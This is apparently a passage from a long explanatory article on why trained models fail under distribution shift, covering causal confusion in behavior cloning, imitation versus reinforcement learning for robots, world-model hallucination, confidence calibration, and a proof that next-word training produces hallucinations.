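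Chen and colleagues also delayed the robot's commands, which on average cost the models about half of their normal success. A delay leaves the camera image alone and changes how the world responds. Agrawal, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Balance Equation-based Distributionally Robust Offline Imitation Learning*, point out that standard imitation assumes the physics stays the same, although friction, mass and motor response all drift on real machines. They prove a limit on how far this can move a policy from its usual situations. If the probabilities of what happens next change by at most ρ at each step, the distribution of situations changes by at most

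ρ / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor, which sets how heavily later steps count, and both changes are in total variation (the largest difference in the probability of any event). With γ at 0.99, a change of 0.001 per step can add up to 0.1. This holds even for a perfect copy of the expert, since the expert would also end up in different situations.

### The brake light

ALVINN used a ditch to steer because the ditch had always been on the right. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), by Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine, is the best-known account of this kind of mistake. It gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The clone is given a view of the road and the dashboard, and has to predict whether the driver is braking.

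Suppose the recording has 10,000 frames and includes 50 stops, each with 20 frames of braking. The light comes on one frame after the driver presses the pedal and goes off one frame after the driver releases it. The rule "brake if the light is on" is therefore wrong twice per stop, in the first frame of braking and in the first frame after braking ends. That makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 frames, so the rule agrees with the driver 99% of the time.

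When the clone drives, the light is off, so it doesn't brake, so the light stays off. It never stops for anyone.

Human reaction time makes it harder for the clone to learn to watch for pedestrians from the 50 frames in which braking begins. If a pedestrian is visible for nine frames before the driver presses the pedal, the driver brakes in only one of every ten frames with a pedestrian in view and the light off. The best prediction in that situation is a 10% chance of braking. A clone that always takes the most likely action keeps going, and one that picks actions at random according to their probabilities may brake too late. A clone that could judge the exact distance at which the driver reacts would do better, but it would have to learn this from 50 frames, while the light already predicts the other 950 frames of braking.

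Recording ten times as much driving gives 500 stops instead of 50. The light rule is still right 99% of the time, and the chance of braking with a pedestrian in view and the light off is still 10%. More data of the same kind makes the estimate more precise without changing what it estimates. The recording would need situations in which the light and the pedestrian don't appear together, and ordinary driving doesn't produce them. Covering the dashboard would help, so the clone can drive better with less information. De Haan and his co-authors reproduced the effect in Atari games by printing the player's previous action on the screen, and clones that could see it played worse.

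In the robot experiments in *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025), models trained on demonstrations from a motion-planning program often got stuck. The demonstrations included many moments when the arm hardly moved. The model receives only the current image, so when the arm stands still, the model gets the same image again and, plausibly, repeats the instruction to stand still. Removing the near-motionless steps, about a third of the data, mostly solved the problem.

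### Driving: predicting the driver and driving the car

In the brake-light example, the clone agrees with the driver 99% of the time but can't drive. Researchers measure agreement with open-loop tests and driving ability with closed-loop tests. An open-loop test compares the model's action with the driver's at each frame of a recording, which continues the same way whatever the model does. In a closed-loop test, the model's action determines the next frame.

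*ChauffeurNet* (2018), a paper from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, by Mayank Bansal, Alex Krizhevsky and Abhijit Ogale, reports that plain behavior cloning on 30 million examples was not enough for complicated driving. It fell short even though the network received an overhead map of the road and other traffic instead of raw camera images, and a separate controller carried out its plan.

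One reason was similar to the problem in the brake-light example. The network's input included the car's own recent positions. In a recording, a car approaching a stop sign is already slowing down, so the network could predict the stop from the slowing and ignore the sign. In closed-loop driving, the recent positions resulted from the network's own driving, so if it hadn't begun to slow, it had no cue to do so. Bansal and his co-authors removed the history from half of the training examples, so the network sometimes had to rely on other cues to stop. They also added artificial disturbances to the recorded driving, much as Pomerleau had, and penalties for collisions and for leaving the road.

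A model can therefore achieve a lower open-loop error by relying more on the wrong cue. Recent positions improve predictions of what the human driver did next, so a developer who compared models only on recordings would keep them as an input. Closed-loop results also need careful interpretation, because a simulator without traffic, like the one Kieto used, contains little that could cause a cloned driving model to make errors.

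### Language models after the data end

A language model's training text has an end date, and facts change after it. Suppose that on that date a model correctly answers 95% of 1,000 questions of the form "Who is the mayor of this town?", with an average confidence of 95%. Over the next year, 200 of the towns elect someone new. The model still gets about 760 answers right, so its accuracy falls to 76%. Its confidence stays at 95% because neither the model nor the questions have changed. The model was calibrated at the end date and is now overconfident by 19 points.

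These numbers are invented, but the example shows why this kind of shift is hard to detect. A system might detect that an image is blurred, but the question about the mayor has the same wording before and after the election. A question about a new event is easier because the model might notice an unfamiliar name.

No training method could have taught the model the result of an election that hadn't happened, so imitation didn't cause the 19-point drop in accuracy. The overconfidence was avoidable, though. A forecaster who knew that a fifth of towns change mayors every year, and that a year had passed, would answer with 76% confidence and be calibrated again. Next-word training gives little practice at this adjustment, because the model is scored on text from the same period as the text it learns from. Testing on a random held-out tenth of the pages doesn't reveal the problem either, because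 the test pages have to be later than the training pages.

### Is imitation to blame, or the data?

Nearly all the robot models above learned mainly by imitation, and all of them are brittle. Imitation may not be the cause, because the models also share a narrow set of demonstrations. The two explanations lead to different remedies.

Fei and colleagues kept the training method but changed the data. They replayed LIBERO demonstrations in scenes with different cameras, lighting, textures, wording, image noise and surrounding objects, and kept more than 20,000 successful runs. Imitation training on these runs raised the success rate of a version of OpenVLA-OFT from 55.6% to 92.8% when the camera moved. When the arm's starting position changed, which the new data did not cover, success rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. Imitation can therefore handle camera changes when the data include similar ones.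 However, the cameras in the new data were only about 5 degrees from those in the test, so the result does not show that the model can handle any viewpoint.

The other way to test the attribution is to keep the task and replace imitation with reinforcement learning. RIPT-VLA in the table above is OpenVLA-OFT with a further stage of reinforcement learning, and it fails almost exactly as often. Liu and colleagues found a larger difference. They trained one copy of OpenVLA on 16,000 demonstrations and another by reinforcement learning in the simulator. Adding more than 16,000 demonstrations had stopped helping. The task was to put an object on a plate or in another container. The table shows some of the 15 changed conditions.

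| Condition | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 78.1% | 93.8% |
| New table surface | 71.9% | 84.4% |
| Strong image noise | 50.5% | 66.7% |
| Unfamiliar object | 45.3% | 71.4% |
| New starting pose of the arm | 33.9% | 79.7% |
| Object moved during the task | 28.6% | 74.5% |

The reinforcement learning model also did better under training conditions, so it is fairer to compare how much of its original success rate each model kept. With a new table surface, both kept about 90%. With a new starting pose, the imitation-trained model kept 43% and the reinforcement learning model kept 85%. In the simulator, the imitation-trained model continued after a missed grasp as if it held the object, while the reinforcement learning model tried again.

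Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov (2026), in *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the experiment and found the same split. Under visual changes, imitation succeeded 74% of the time and reinforcement learning 76%. Under changes to positions and movement, imitation succeeded 46% of the time and reinforcement learning 82%. Their imitation model averaged 62% over all the changed conditions, compared with about 55% for Liu and colleagues' model, although it trained on only 2,000 demonstrations and for far fewer steps. Part of the published gap between the methods was therefore due to a weaker imitation baseline.

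These experiments don't separate the effect of imitation from the effect of the data, because reinforcement learning collects its own data during training. Liu and colleagues show that its runs covered a wider area and more gripper angles than the demonstrations did. The runs also included recoveries from missed grasps, which the demonstrations lacked. They didn't include new kinds of image noise or texture, which would explain why reinforcement learning had little advantage under those changes. The data may also explain the result for RIPT-VLA, which already succeeded on nearly every attempt when reinforcement learning began and so had few failures to learn from.

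Separating the two explanations requires training both methods on the same recordings. Offline reinforcement learning makes this possible because it learns from a fixed dataset that includes rewards, without trying anything out. Mediratta, You and colleagues (2024), in *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compared it with behavior cloning and ordinary reinforcement learning in environments none of them had trained on. All the methods that learned from fixed data did worse than ordinary reinforcement learning, which could interact with its environment. According to *A Study of Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier version of the study that used video games and a simulated shopping site, behavior cloning typically did better than offline reinforcement learning, so replacing imitation with rewards did not make the models more robust when the data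 was fixed.

The result depends on who produced the recordings. *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) repeated the comparison in multi-agent games, using recordings of mixed quality instead of expert ones, and an offline reinforcement learning method performed best in every environment. A clone copies both the mistakes and the successes in its data, and rewards help a learner tell them apart. *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (2022) finds that offline reinforcement learning can outperform cloning even with only expert data in some environments, such as those where rewards are rare.

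On this evidence, imitation-trained systems fail when conditions change mainly because their dataset is fixed. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial, warns that distribution shift threatens any policy that learns from a fixed dataset. Imitation adds another weakness when the recordings include bad behavior. Imitation also makes a narrow dataset more likely, because experts seldom make the mistakes that a learner needs to see corrected.

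### Predicting the failures of a world model

A world model predicts how a video will continue after a given action, so a robot or game-playing program can use it to test plans. Like an imitator, it learns from recordings, but it predicts the environment rather than an expert's choices. If world models are brittle in the same way, copying an expert can't be the whole cause of the brittleness.

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a world model with 350 million parameters on about 20 million frames from 200 simulated control tasks and games. It often produced smooth, believable video that didn't match the simulator. Given a maze that was not in its data, it might put the player and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a maze it had seen in training. In other cases it showed much the same future whatever the player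 did. It could also lose track of events after several steps, so that a ball in Pong teleported back into play after a point.

Hansen and Wang tested three warning signs, none of which needs the correct answer:

- The model turns its predicted frame into an image and back into its internal code. If the code changes a lot on the way, the frame is unlike anything the model knows how to represent.
- The model builds each prediction in several small steps. If the prediction keeps changing in the later steps, the model has little to go on.
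- The model predicts the same moment several times from different random starting points. If the predictions disagree, the outcome is uncertain.

All three signs are larger in scenes with a lot of movement, so Hansen and Wang divided each by the amount of movement. They then compared the signs with the model's actual errors on 9,000 short sequences it had not trained on. The rank correlation was about 0.80 for each sign, where 1 would mean that ranking the sequences by the sign and by the error gave exactly the same order. The sequences came from tasks in the training set, so this is mainly evidence about unfamiliar moments in familiar tasks. The errors clustered in situations rare in the data, especially at the edges of the area the recorded players had visited.

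Hansen and Wang argue that hallucination in world models is mainly a problem of data coverage. The 20 tasks with the most frames made up 26% of their dataset, and the 20 with the fewest made up only 0.7%. When they gave every task an equal share of training, predictions improved and all three warning signs fell. This did not help on ten tasks that were missing from the data, where the quality of the model's images stayed at about 17 decibels, compared with 38 on familiar tasks. Further training that included 50 new recordings of each task raised it to between 35 and 38.

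The effect of the extra training also depended on what the new recordings showed. Before it, a planner using the model scored 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. After training on recordings in which nobody touched the controls, the model drew the new scenes well, but the planner's score fell to 0.16. The score was 0.36 with recordings of people playing, and 0.33 when the program chose its own actions to seek out situations with a high warning sign. These scores come from three attempts per task in simulation, and Hansen and Wang leave open whether larger models or real robots would behave the same way.

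## Why can a model be confident about unfamiliar inputs?

A model trained to copy people also copies how certain they sound. Encyclopedias rarely contain the words "I don't know", so a model trained on them will rarely produce those words. This doesn't explain why the probabilities behind its answers would be too high. The logarithmic loss is a proper scoring rule, so a model that fits its data well should be calibrated on new data of the same kind.

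### What the logarithmic loss guarantees

Consider every place in the source text where a particular context occurs. Let q(y) be the share of those places in which y comes next, and let p(y) be the probability that the model gives to y. The average loss in that context is

−Σ q(y) ln p(y) = −Σ q(y) ln q(y) + Σ q(y) ln [q(y) / p(y)]

The first sum on the right measures how unpredictable the text is and does not depend on the model. The second sum, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when p and q are identical and positive otherwise. The average loss is therefore lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true shares. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) describes this as a standard result. A model that reaches this minimum is calibrated. In each context where it gives its top choice a probability of 0.7, that choice comes next 70% of the time,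 so the same is true across all such contexts together.

No real model reaches that minimum, but calibration requires much less. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, prove that a model is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions exactly when no adjustment based on its confidence alone would lower its loss. Suppose a model is 70% confident on a group of questions and gets 60% of them right. Its average loss on whether the top answer is right is

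−0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 = 0.696

An overconfident model that is right 60% of the time could reduce its average log loss to 0.673 by lowering its confidence to 60%, without learning anything new. Nakkiran and colleagues assume, with only partial proof, that pre-training makes such easy improvements, provided the model can predict how its own answers will be distributed before it starts writing one.

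### Base language models are mostly well calibrated

The best-known early test is *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), which studied Anthropic's base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. The models answered multiple-choice questions with lettered options, and the probability a model gave each letter was used as its confidence in that option. The largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of tests, including one built around common misconceptions. Calibration improved with model size and with a few worked examples in the prompt.

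Calibration and accuracy both got worse when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above". Even the largest model chose that option too rarely. To choose it, a model has to judge whether any of the other answers is right, not just compare them with each other.

Nakkiran and colleagues extended the test to questions without listed options. For each question they drew 50 answers from the model, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers mean "Paris", the confidence is 70%. They ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama families. The questions covered trivia, school and competition mathematics, and facts chosen to be hard for earlier chatbots.

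Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a word or a sentence. Size had no clear effect, unlike in the results of Kadavath and colleagues, and even models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated. Base models that reasoned step by step first were underconfident in mathematics, because their most common answer was almost always right but often made up well under 100% of the samples. This fits the theory, since a model that has to work out an answer can't predict it in advance.

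Models with further training were often overconfident, mostly because of preference tuning and reinforcement learning. In one family of Mistral models, the version with only supervised fine-tuning was much better calibrated than the preference-tuned one. Supervised fine-tuning also uses the logarithmic loss, so these results suggest that imitation itself is not the source of overconfidence on familiar questions.

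However, this confidence is measured across 50 answers, and a user usually sees only one. An answer that the model would give 30% of the time can sound as firm as one it would give 95% of the time.

### Where the guarantee ends

The loss is an average over the inputs in the training data, weighted by how often each occurs:

total loss = Σ P(x) × (loss on input x)

Training minimizes the average loss over the dataset, so an input that never occurs there has no effect on the loss. Two models with identical predictions on the training data have identical losses, even if one is 10% confident in its answer to an unfamiliar input and the other is 99% confident. If an input makes up one example in a million, even a high loss of 10 on it adds only 0.00001 to the average. The model's predictions on unseen or rare inputs therefore depend largely on its architecture, its starting weights and what it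 learned from other inputs.

Models can be either underconfident or overconfident on unfamiliar inputs. Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict the probability that they could answer a question correctly. After training on trivia, the largest model's predictions were well calibrated on new trivia questions. On other tasks they were often poorly calibrated, and mostly too low. For example, the model gave uniformly low predictions on a test of guessing the last word of a passage. Training on four kinds of task instead of one improved calibration on school mathematics, but the model went from underconfident to overconfident on those problems.

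Unfamiliar inputs don't automatically make a model overconfident. Researchers have explained this overconfidence in most detail for image classifiers, which train on the logarithmic loss to predict the label that a person gave each picture.

### Confidence that grows with distance

A classifier computes a score for each class and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. Suppose there are two classes and their scores are 2 and 1. The probability of the first is

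e² / (e² + e¹) = 7.39 / 10.11 = 73%

If both scores are ten times larger, 20 and 10, the probability is above 99.99%. Softmax depends on the difference between the scores, which has grown from 1 to 10, even though their ratio is the same.

The difference between a classifier's scores can grow as inputs become less familiar, making the classifier more confident. For example, a classifier might separate sheep from goats by weight, with even odds at 60 kilograms and the sheep score gaining 1 on the goat score for every 10 kilograms above that. It would label a 70-kilogram animal a sheep with 73% confidence, and a 160-kilogram calf, which is neither, a sheep with more than 99.99% confidence.

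*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a very common type of neural network becomes highly confident as inputs move far from the training data. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. A network of these units divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every score is a linear function of the input. Multiplying any input by larger and larger numbers moves it outward along a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line can't return to one it has left, and because there are finitely many, it eventually enters a region and stays there. From then on the scores change at constant rates, the leading class pulls further ahead, and its probability approaches 100%.

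The proof needs one mild condition, that no two classes have exactly the same weights in a region, and the result holds for almost every starting input. Hein and colleagues tested the result by scaling up images of random noise until their classifiers were 99.9% confident. The median scaling factor was 8.1 for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories such as cats and trucks, and 1.5 for one trained on handwritten digits.

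Real images have limited brightness, so they can't be scaled without limit and the theorem doesn't strictly apply. But when the researchers limited the scaled noise to the allowed brightness range, each of four classifiers still assigned more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of the images. The theorem is even less applicable to text, because a prompt consists of tokens from a fixed vocabulary and can't be scaled this way. The result therefore doesn't show that language models are overconfident about strange questions, but it does show that a network can become more certain as inputs get further from its training data.

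Some classifiers do become uncertain far from their training data. Hein and colleagues give the example of radial basis function networks, whose scores depend on the distance to the training examples and shrink to zero far away from them. With ten classes, such a network's confidence falls toward 10%.

### Detecting unfamiliar images

*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes a simple way to detect unfamiliar inputs, which is to reject any input on which the model's confidence is below a threshold. Hein and colleagues tested this on the CIFAR-10 classifier. They set the threshold so that 95% of CIFAR-10 test images passed and counted how many other images also passed. They also tested a version trained on both real and noise images, with an extra loss term that pushed its confidence on noise down to the 10% expected from guessing.

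| Images | Confidence, normal training | Share that passed | Confidence, trained with noise | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (familiar) | 94.9% | 95% | 94.6% | 95% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 78.3% | 32.7% | 14.6% |
| Other small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 76.4% | 71.5% | 76.1% | 72.0% |
| Classrooms | 73.8% | 66.7% | 73.5% | 68.0% |
| Random noise | 82.5% | 81.8% | 10.0% | 0.0% |

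With normal training, confidence was lower on unfamiliar images, but not by enough to separate them from familiar ones. The classifier, which sorts images into ten classes of animals and vehicles, had an average confidence of 82.5% on pure noise. Training with noise, using an added loss term, fixed this overconfidence on noise and greatly improved results on house numbers, with the same accuracy on CIFAR-10. It made no real difference on photographs, which look much more like the training images than noise does. The added term constrains the model only around the inputs it covers.

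Another approach changes the model's outputs. Like ALVINN, a CIFAR-10 classifier has no output for "none of these", so its probabilities for the ten categories must add up to 100% whatever the picture shows. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class and proves that this prevents arbitrarily high confidence in the real classes far from the data. In a ReLU network, the extra class dominates as the input moves away from the data. Unfamiliar photographs may not be far enough away for this guarantee to help.

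More recently, Barker, Bethell and Gerasimou (2026), in *Gradual Uncertainty Refinement via Noise-Driven Curriculum*, trained a second model on top of a finished one, using noise to teach it when to be uncertain. They report that it detects unfamiliar images and images altered to fool the classifier better, with no loss of performance on familiar ones.

### Training past the right answer

Overconfidence also occurs on familiar kinds of input. The calibration guarantee applies to a model that minimizes the average loss over everything the data source could produce, but training minimizes the loss on a finite sample, which a large network can fit almost perfectly.

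Suppose a network classifies a training image correctly with 90% confidence, which gives a loss of 0.105. If training doubles all the scores, the confidence rises to 98.8% and the loss falls to 0.012, even though its answer hasn't changed. Once a network gets nearly every training image right, it can keep reducing its loss by becoming more confident about all of them. Guo and colleagues identify this as a likely reason why larger networks are less well calibrated.

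If the network is right on only 80% of the new images to which it gives 90% confidence, its average loss on them is 0.54. Doubling the scores raises the loss to 0.89, because the network then gives the correct class a probability of only 1.2% on the images it gets wrong.

Guo and colleagues saw this pattern in a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 categories. Late in training, the loss on test images rose even as the error rate fell from 29% to 27%. Developers who choose the most accurate network will therefore tend to choose an overconfident one. Guo and colleagues also found worse calibration in deeper and wider networks and in those with less weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. They don't claim to have proved that these features cause the poor calibration.

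The standard measure of the problem is the expected calibration error. It groups predictions into bins by confidence and is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, with bins that hold more predictions counting for more. The error was 16.5% for the 110-layer network and 4.9% for a much smaller design from the 1990s.

This mechanism probably affects base language models less because they train on far more data. Guo and colleagues' networks trained many times on the same 45,000 CIFAR images, while the largest K2-Horizon model trained on about 17 trillion tokens. Many of those tokens follow contexts that allow several continuations, so a model can't simply drive every probability toward 100%.

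### Temperature scaling

The usual remedy is to shrink the scores after training. Temperature scaling divides every score by the same number T before applying softmax. If T is 2, scores of 2 and 1 become 1 and 0.5, and confidence in the top answer falls from 73% to 62%. Developers choose T by minimizing the logarithmic loss on a validation set, which is data held back from training. The order of the scores doesn't change, so the top answer and the accuracy stay the same.

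In Guo and colleagues' tests, this one number cut the 110-layer network's calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3%. It did about as well as or better than methods with far more adjustable parameters, some of which overfitted the validation set. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) still calls it the simplest and most effective way to calibrate a trained classifier.

Temperature scaling assumes that the validation data come from the same source as the data the model sees in use. It also can't correct the growth that Hein and colleagues describe. At a temperature of 2, scores of 20 and 10 still give 99.3% confidence, and scaling the input up further undoes the correction completely. With two classes, temperature scaling also keeps predictions in the same order of confidence, so it can't help a threshold separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

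### Overconfidence before any training

Cheon and Paik (2026), in *Brain-inspired warm-up training with random noise for uncertainty calibration* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*), trace part of the problem to the network's state before training. They found that a new network with random weights, the usual starting point, often strongly favors particular classes even though it has learned nothing. Its accuracy is at the level of guessing, but its confidence is well above that.

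*Pretraining with random noise for uncertainty calibration*, a 2024 preprint, describes a remedy, which is a warm-up stage before training on the real data. The inputs are random noise, and the labels are also random, with new ones drawn at every step. Because the labels are unrelated to the inputs, no prediction can beat guessing. With ten classes, the lowest possible average loss is ln 10, or about 2.30, and the network reaches it only by giving each class a probability of 10%. This works because average logarithmic loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true ones, the same property that calibrates base models.

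The researchers then trained the networks on 500 to 32,000 CIFAR-10 images. Networks without the warm-up started overconfident and stayed that way. With the warm-up, confidence rose roughly in step with accuracy, and final calibration was better at every combination of network depth and dataset size they tried. The gain was largest for deep networks with little data, where overconfidence is usually worst. The warmed-up networks were also less confident about images of house numbers, which they had not trained on, so a simple confidence threshold detected those images more reliably.

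Cheon and Paik go too far in calling random initialization the underlying cause of miscalibration. Language models also start from random weights, yet the base models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested were mostly well calibrated on ordinary questions. With enough data, training evidently corrects a model's initial bias on inputs similar to its training data. The starting weights plausibly matter more on unfamiliar inputs, where training does little to change their effect. Cheon and Paik also used small networks, with two to six layers, and did not test the warm-up on a language model, though they expect it to work on any model that outputs probabilities.

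### Ensembles

Random starting weights can also be useful. An ensemble consists of several networks that train separately on the same data from different starting weights, and its prediction is the average of their probabilities. Where the data determine the answer, the networks mostly agree. Elsewhere they may not. Suppose five networks are each 95% confident in one of two classes, but three choose the first class and two choose the second. The average probability for the first class is

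0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 59%

Each of the five networks in the ensemble is confident in its own prediction, but their predictions differ, which indicates uncertainty. Hansen and Wang similarly measured how much their world model's predictions differed between random starting points.

The method fails if all the networks make the same mistake. Five classifiers that separate sheep from goats by weight would all call a calf a sheep.

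### How the remedies hold up when conditions change

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, compared these methods on data that became steadily less like the training set. They distorted photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, each at five strengths. They also tested the methods on rotated digits, newsgroup posts on new topics, and 37 million online advertising records with some of the information randomly replaced.

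Accuracy fell as the shift increased, and calibration got worse with every method, so users couldn't rely on a drop in confidence to warn them. Good calibration on ordinary test data usually didn't carry over to shifted data. Temperature scaling worked well on the original data and under small shifts, but its calibration error rose sharply under larger ones. On the advertising data, it gave worse Brier scores than no adjustment.

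Ensembles did best overall, and five networks gave most of the benefit of a much larger ensemble. Doubling the width of a single network brought no similar gain under medium or strong shift, so size alone didn't explain the ensembles' advantage. On handwritten digits, a Bayesian method that learns a range of values for each weight did better than ensembles, but it was hard to train on larger problems. An ensemble of five networks also requires five training runs, which would be impractical for the largest language models.

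Completely unfamiliar inputs were harder still. When Ovadia and colleagues gave digit classifiers pictures of letters, most methods produced confident predictions of digits.

Later work has improved on these methods only partly. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) covers eight image tasks with naturally occurring shifts instead of artificial distortions. The most robust methods for adjusting a finished model also used a small number of images unrelated to the task. Methods designed for shifted data weren't necessarily much better than simpler ones. The best change to training combined label smoothing, which sets the target for the correct class slightly below 100%, with a loss term that rewards spreading probability across classes.

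Roschewitz and colleagues found that better calibration under shift often made calibration on familiar data worse. This can happen when a developer lowers a model's confidence on all inputs. Suppose a classifier is 95% confident on both clear and blurred images, but is 95% accurate on the clear ones and 70% accurate on the blurred ones. Lowering its confidence to 80% everywhere leaves it overconfident by 10 points on blurred images and makes it underconfident by 15 points on clear ones. Avoiding this trade-off requires a signal that distinguishes blurred images from clear ones, which a single correction to the confidence doesn't provide.

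## Why does a model trained on true text still state falsehoods?

Web text contains many mistakes, and a model that imitates it will repeat some of them. Removing every mistake would help, but *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proved that next-word training leads a model to make false statements even when all its training text is true. A revised version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), includes the same theorem and expands the discussion of how benchmarks reward guessing.

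"Why Language Models Hallucinate" uses birthdays as its main example. In May 2025 the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

The theorem can't apply to every model, because some never state a falsehood. A model that always writes "I don't know" makes no errors, and neither does one that only recites true documents from its training data. But both are bad at predicting new text, and next-word training would not produce either. The proof therefore ties errors to calibration, which next-word training tends to produce.

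### Using a language model as a classifier

Kalai and colleagues relate writing true statements to recognizing them. They divide the plausible statements on a subject into valid ones, V, which include "I don't know", and errors, E. They then define a test in which half the items come from the training text, in proportion to how often they occur there, and half are errors picked at random. The task is to label each item valid or invalid.

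A language model can do this without further training, because it already assigns a probability to every statement. The rule is to label a statement valid if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and invalid otherwise. If m is the share of items that this rule labels wrongly, then for any language model

error rate when generating ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors. It is usually small, because there are many more ways to be wrong than right. A birthday question has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates, so the ratio is about 0.005.

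The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. Statements that the model gives a probability above 1/|E| make up some share of the training distribution and some share of the model's own output, and δ is the difference between the two shares. If the shares are 60% and 55%, δ is 0.05.

Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the rule labels every date invalid. Its only mistake is the true date, which makes up half the test, so m is 0.5. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. If the model can't answer "I don't know", the bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

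### Why calibration forces errors

The proof treats statements above and below the threshold separately. A false statement above the threshold makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability of more than 1/|E|. Each such mistake therefore adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate when generating text as to its error rate on the test.

Below the threshold, the labeling mistakes are true statements to which the model gives too little probability. Suppose these make up 20% of the training distribution. If δ is zero, 20% of the model's output must also come from below the threshold. Very little of that output can be true, because there are only |V| true statements and each one below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so nearly all of it is false.

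A model that always says "I don't know" can avoid errors despite the bound because it is badly calibrated in this sense. If the training text always states the date, "I don't know" makes up all of the model's output and none of the text, so δ is 1. The bound is then below zero, which is consistent with a model that makes no errors.

Next-word training works against this escape, because rescaling the probabilities would lower the loss of any model with a nonzero δ. The theorem requires calibration only at a single threshold, a much weaker condition than low expected calibration error.

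In the birthday example, the model gives each date a probability of 1/365, which is not overconfident because the model doesn't know the birthday. But a reader sees only the one date the model writes, with no warning that it is a guess.

### Errors from a weak model

By this bound, anything that causes a model to mislabel statements also causes it to state falsehoods. One such cause is that the model is too simple for the task. A trigram model, a type common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicts each word from the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", it uses only the words "out of", so the probability of "her mind" is the same in both cases, as is that of "his mind". Kalai and colleagues prove that any trigram model is wrong at least half the time on this pair.

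Counting letters is a more recent example. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 said that "DEEPSEEK" has two or three Ds. Language models read the word as tokens, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes its letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a better model for this task, reasons step by step before answering. It spells out the word and reliably gets the right answer of one.

### Facts that appear only once

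However capable a model is, it can learn some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, only by seeing them. Kalai and colleagues call these facts arbitrary, meaning that the right answer to each question is random and unrelated to the answers to other questions.

A method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953 can estimate from the training data how often a model will meet a fact it has never seen. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 12 of them belong to species that appear only once in the notebook. The chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 12%. The order of the sightings is arbitrary, so each of the 100 birds was equally likely to come last, and 12 of them would then have been the first of their species.

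If 20% of the training examples state a person's birthday that no other example states, then about 20% of the birthdays in further text from the same source will belong to people whose birthdays the model has never seen. The model can only guess at these, and a guess is wrong 364 times out of 365.

The theorem counts errors on facts that never appeared in the training data. The number of facts that appeared exactly once helps estimate how many others are missing, but the theorem does not show that a model will get the once-seen facts wrong.

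The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* contains the proof. Since the training data contain no information about an unseen birthday, the true date can be treated as if it were drawn at random after training ends. Any classifier is then wrong about that birthday half the time on average, and the general bound multiplies this error rate by 2, which gives 1.

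### A floor for birthdays

With N training examples, the result is that with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The 2/364 is the ratio of valid to wrong answers, and the term with N accounts for random variation in the sample. If s = 20% and N = 100 million, the natural logarithm of N is 18.4 and the sampling term is 145.5/10,000, or 1.5%. Subtracting this and the 0.5% for 2/364 from s leaves a floor of about 18%, less the miscalibration term δ.

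Kalai and colleagues also prove an upper limit by describing a calibrated learner that makes only slightly more errors than this. It memorizes every answer in the training data and, for other questions, picks one of the possible answers at random. Its error rate is at most s − s/365 + 13/√N.

| Training examples | Floor when s is 20% and δ is zero | Limit for the calibrated learner |
|---|---|---|
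| 10,000 | None (the formula gives −71%) | 32.9% |
| 1 million | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 18.0% | 20.1% |

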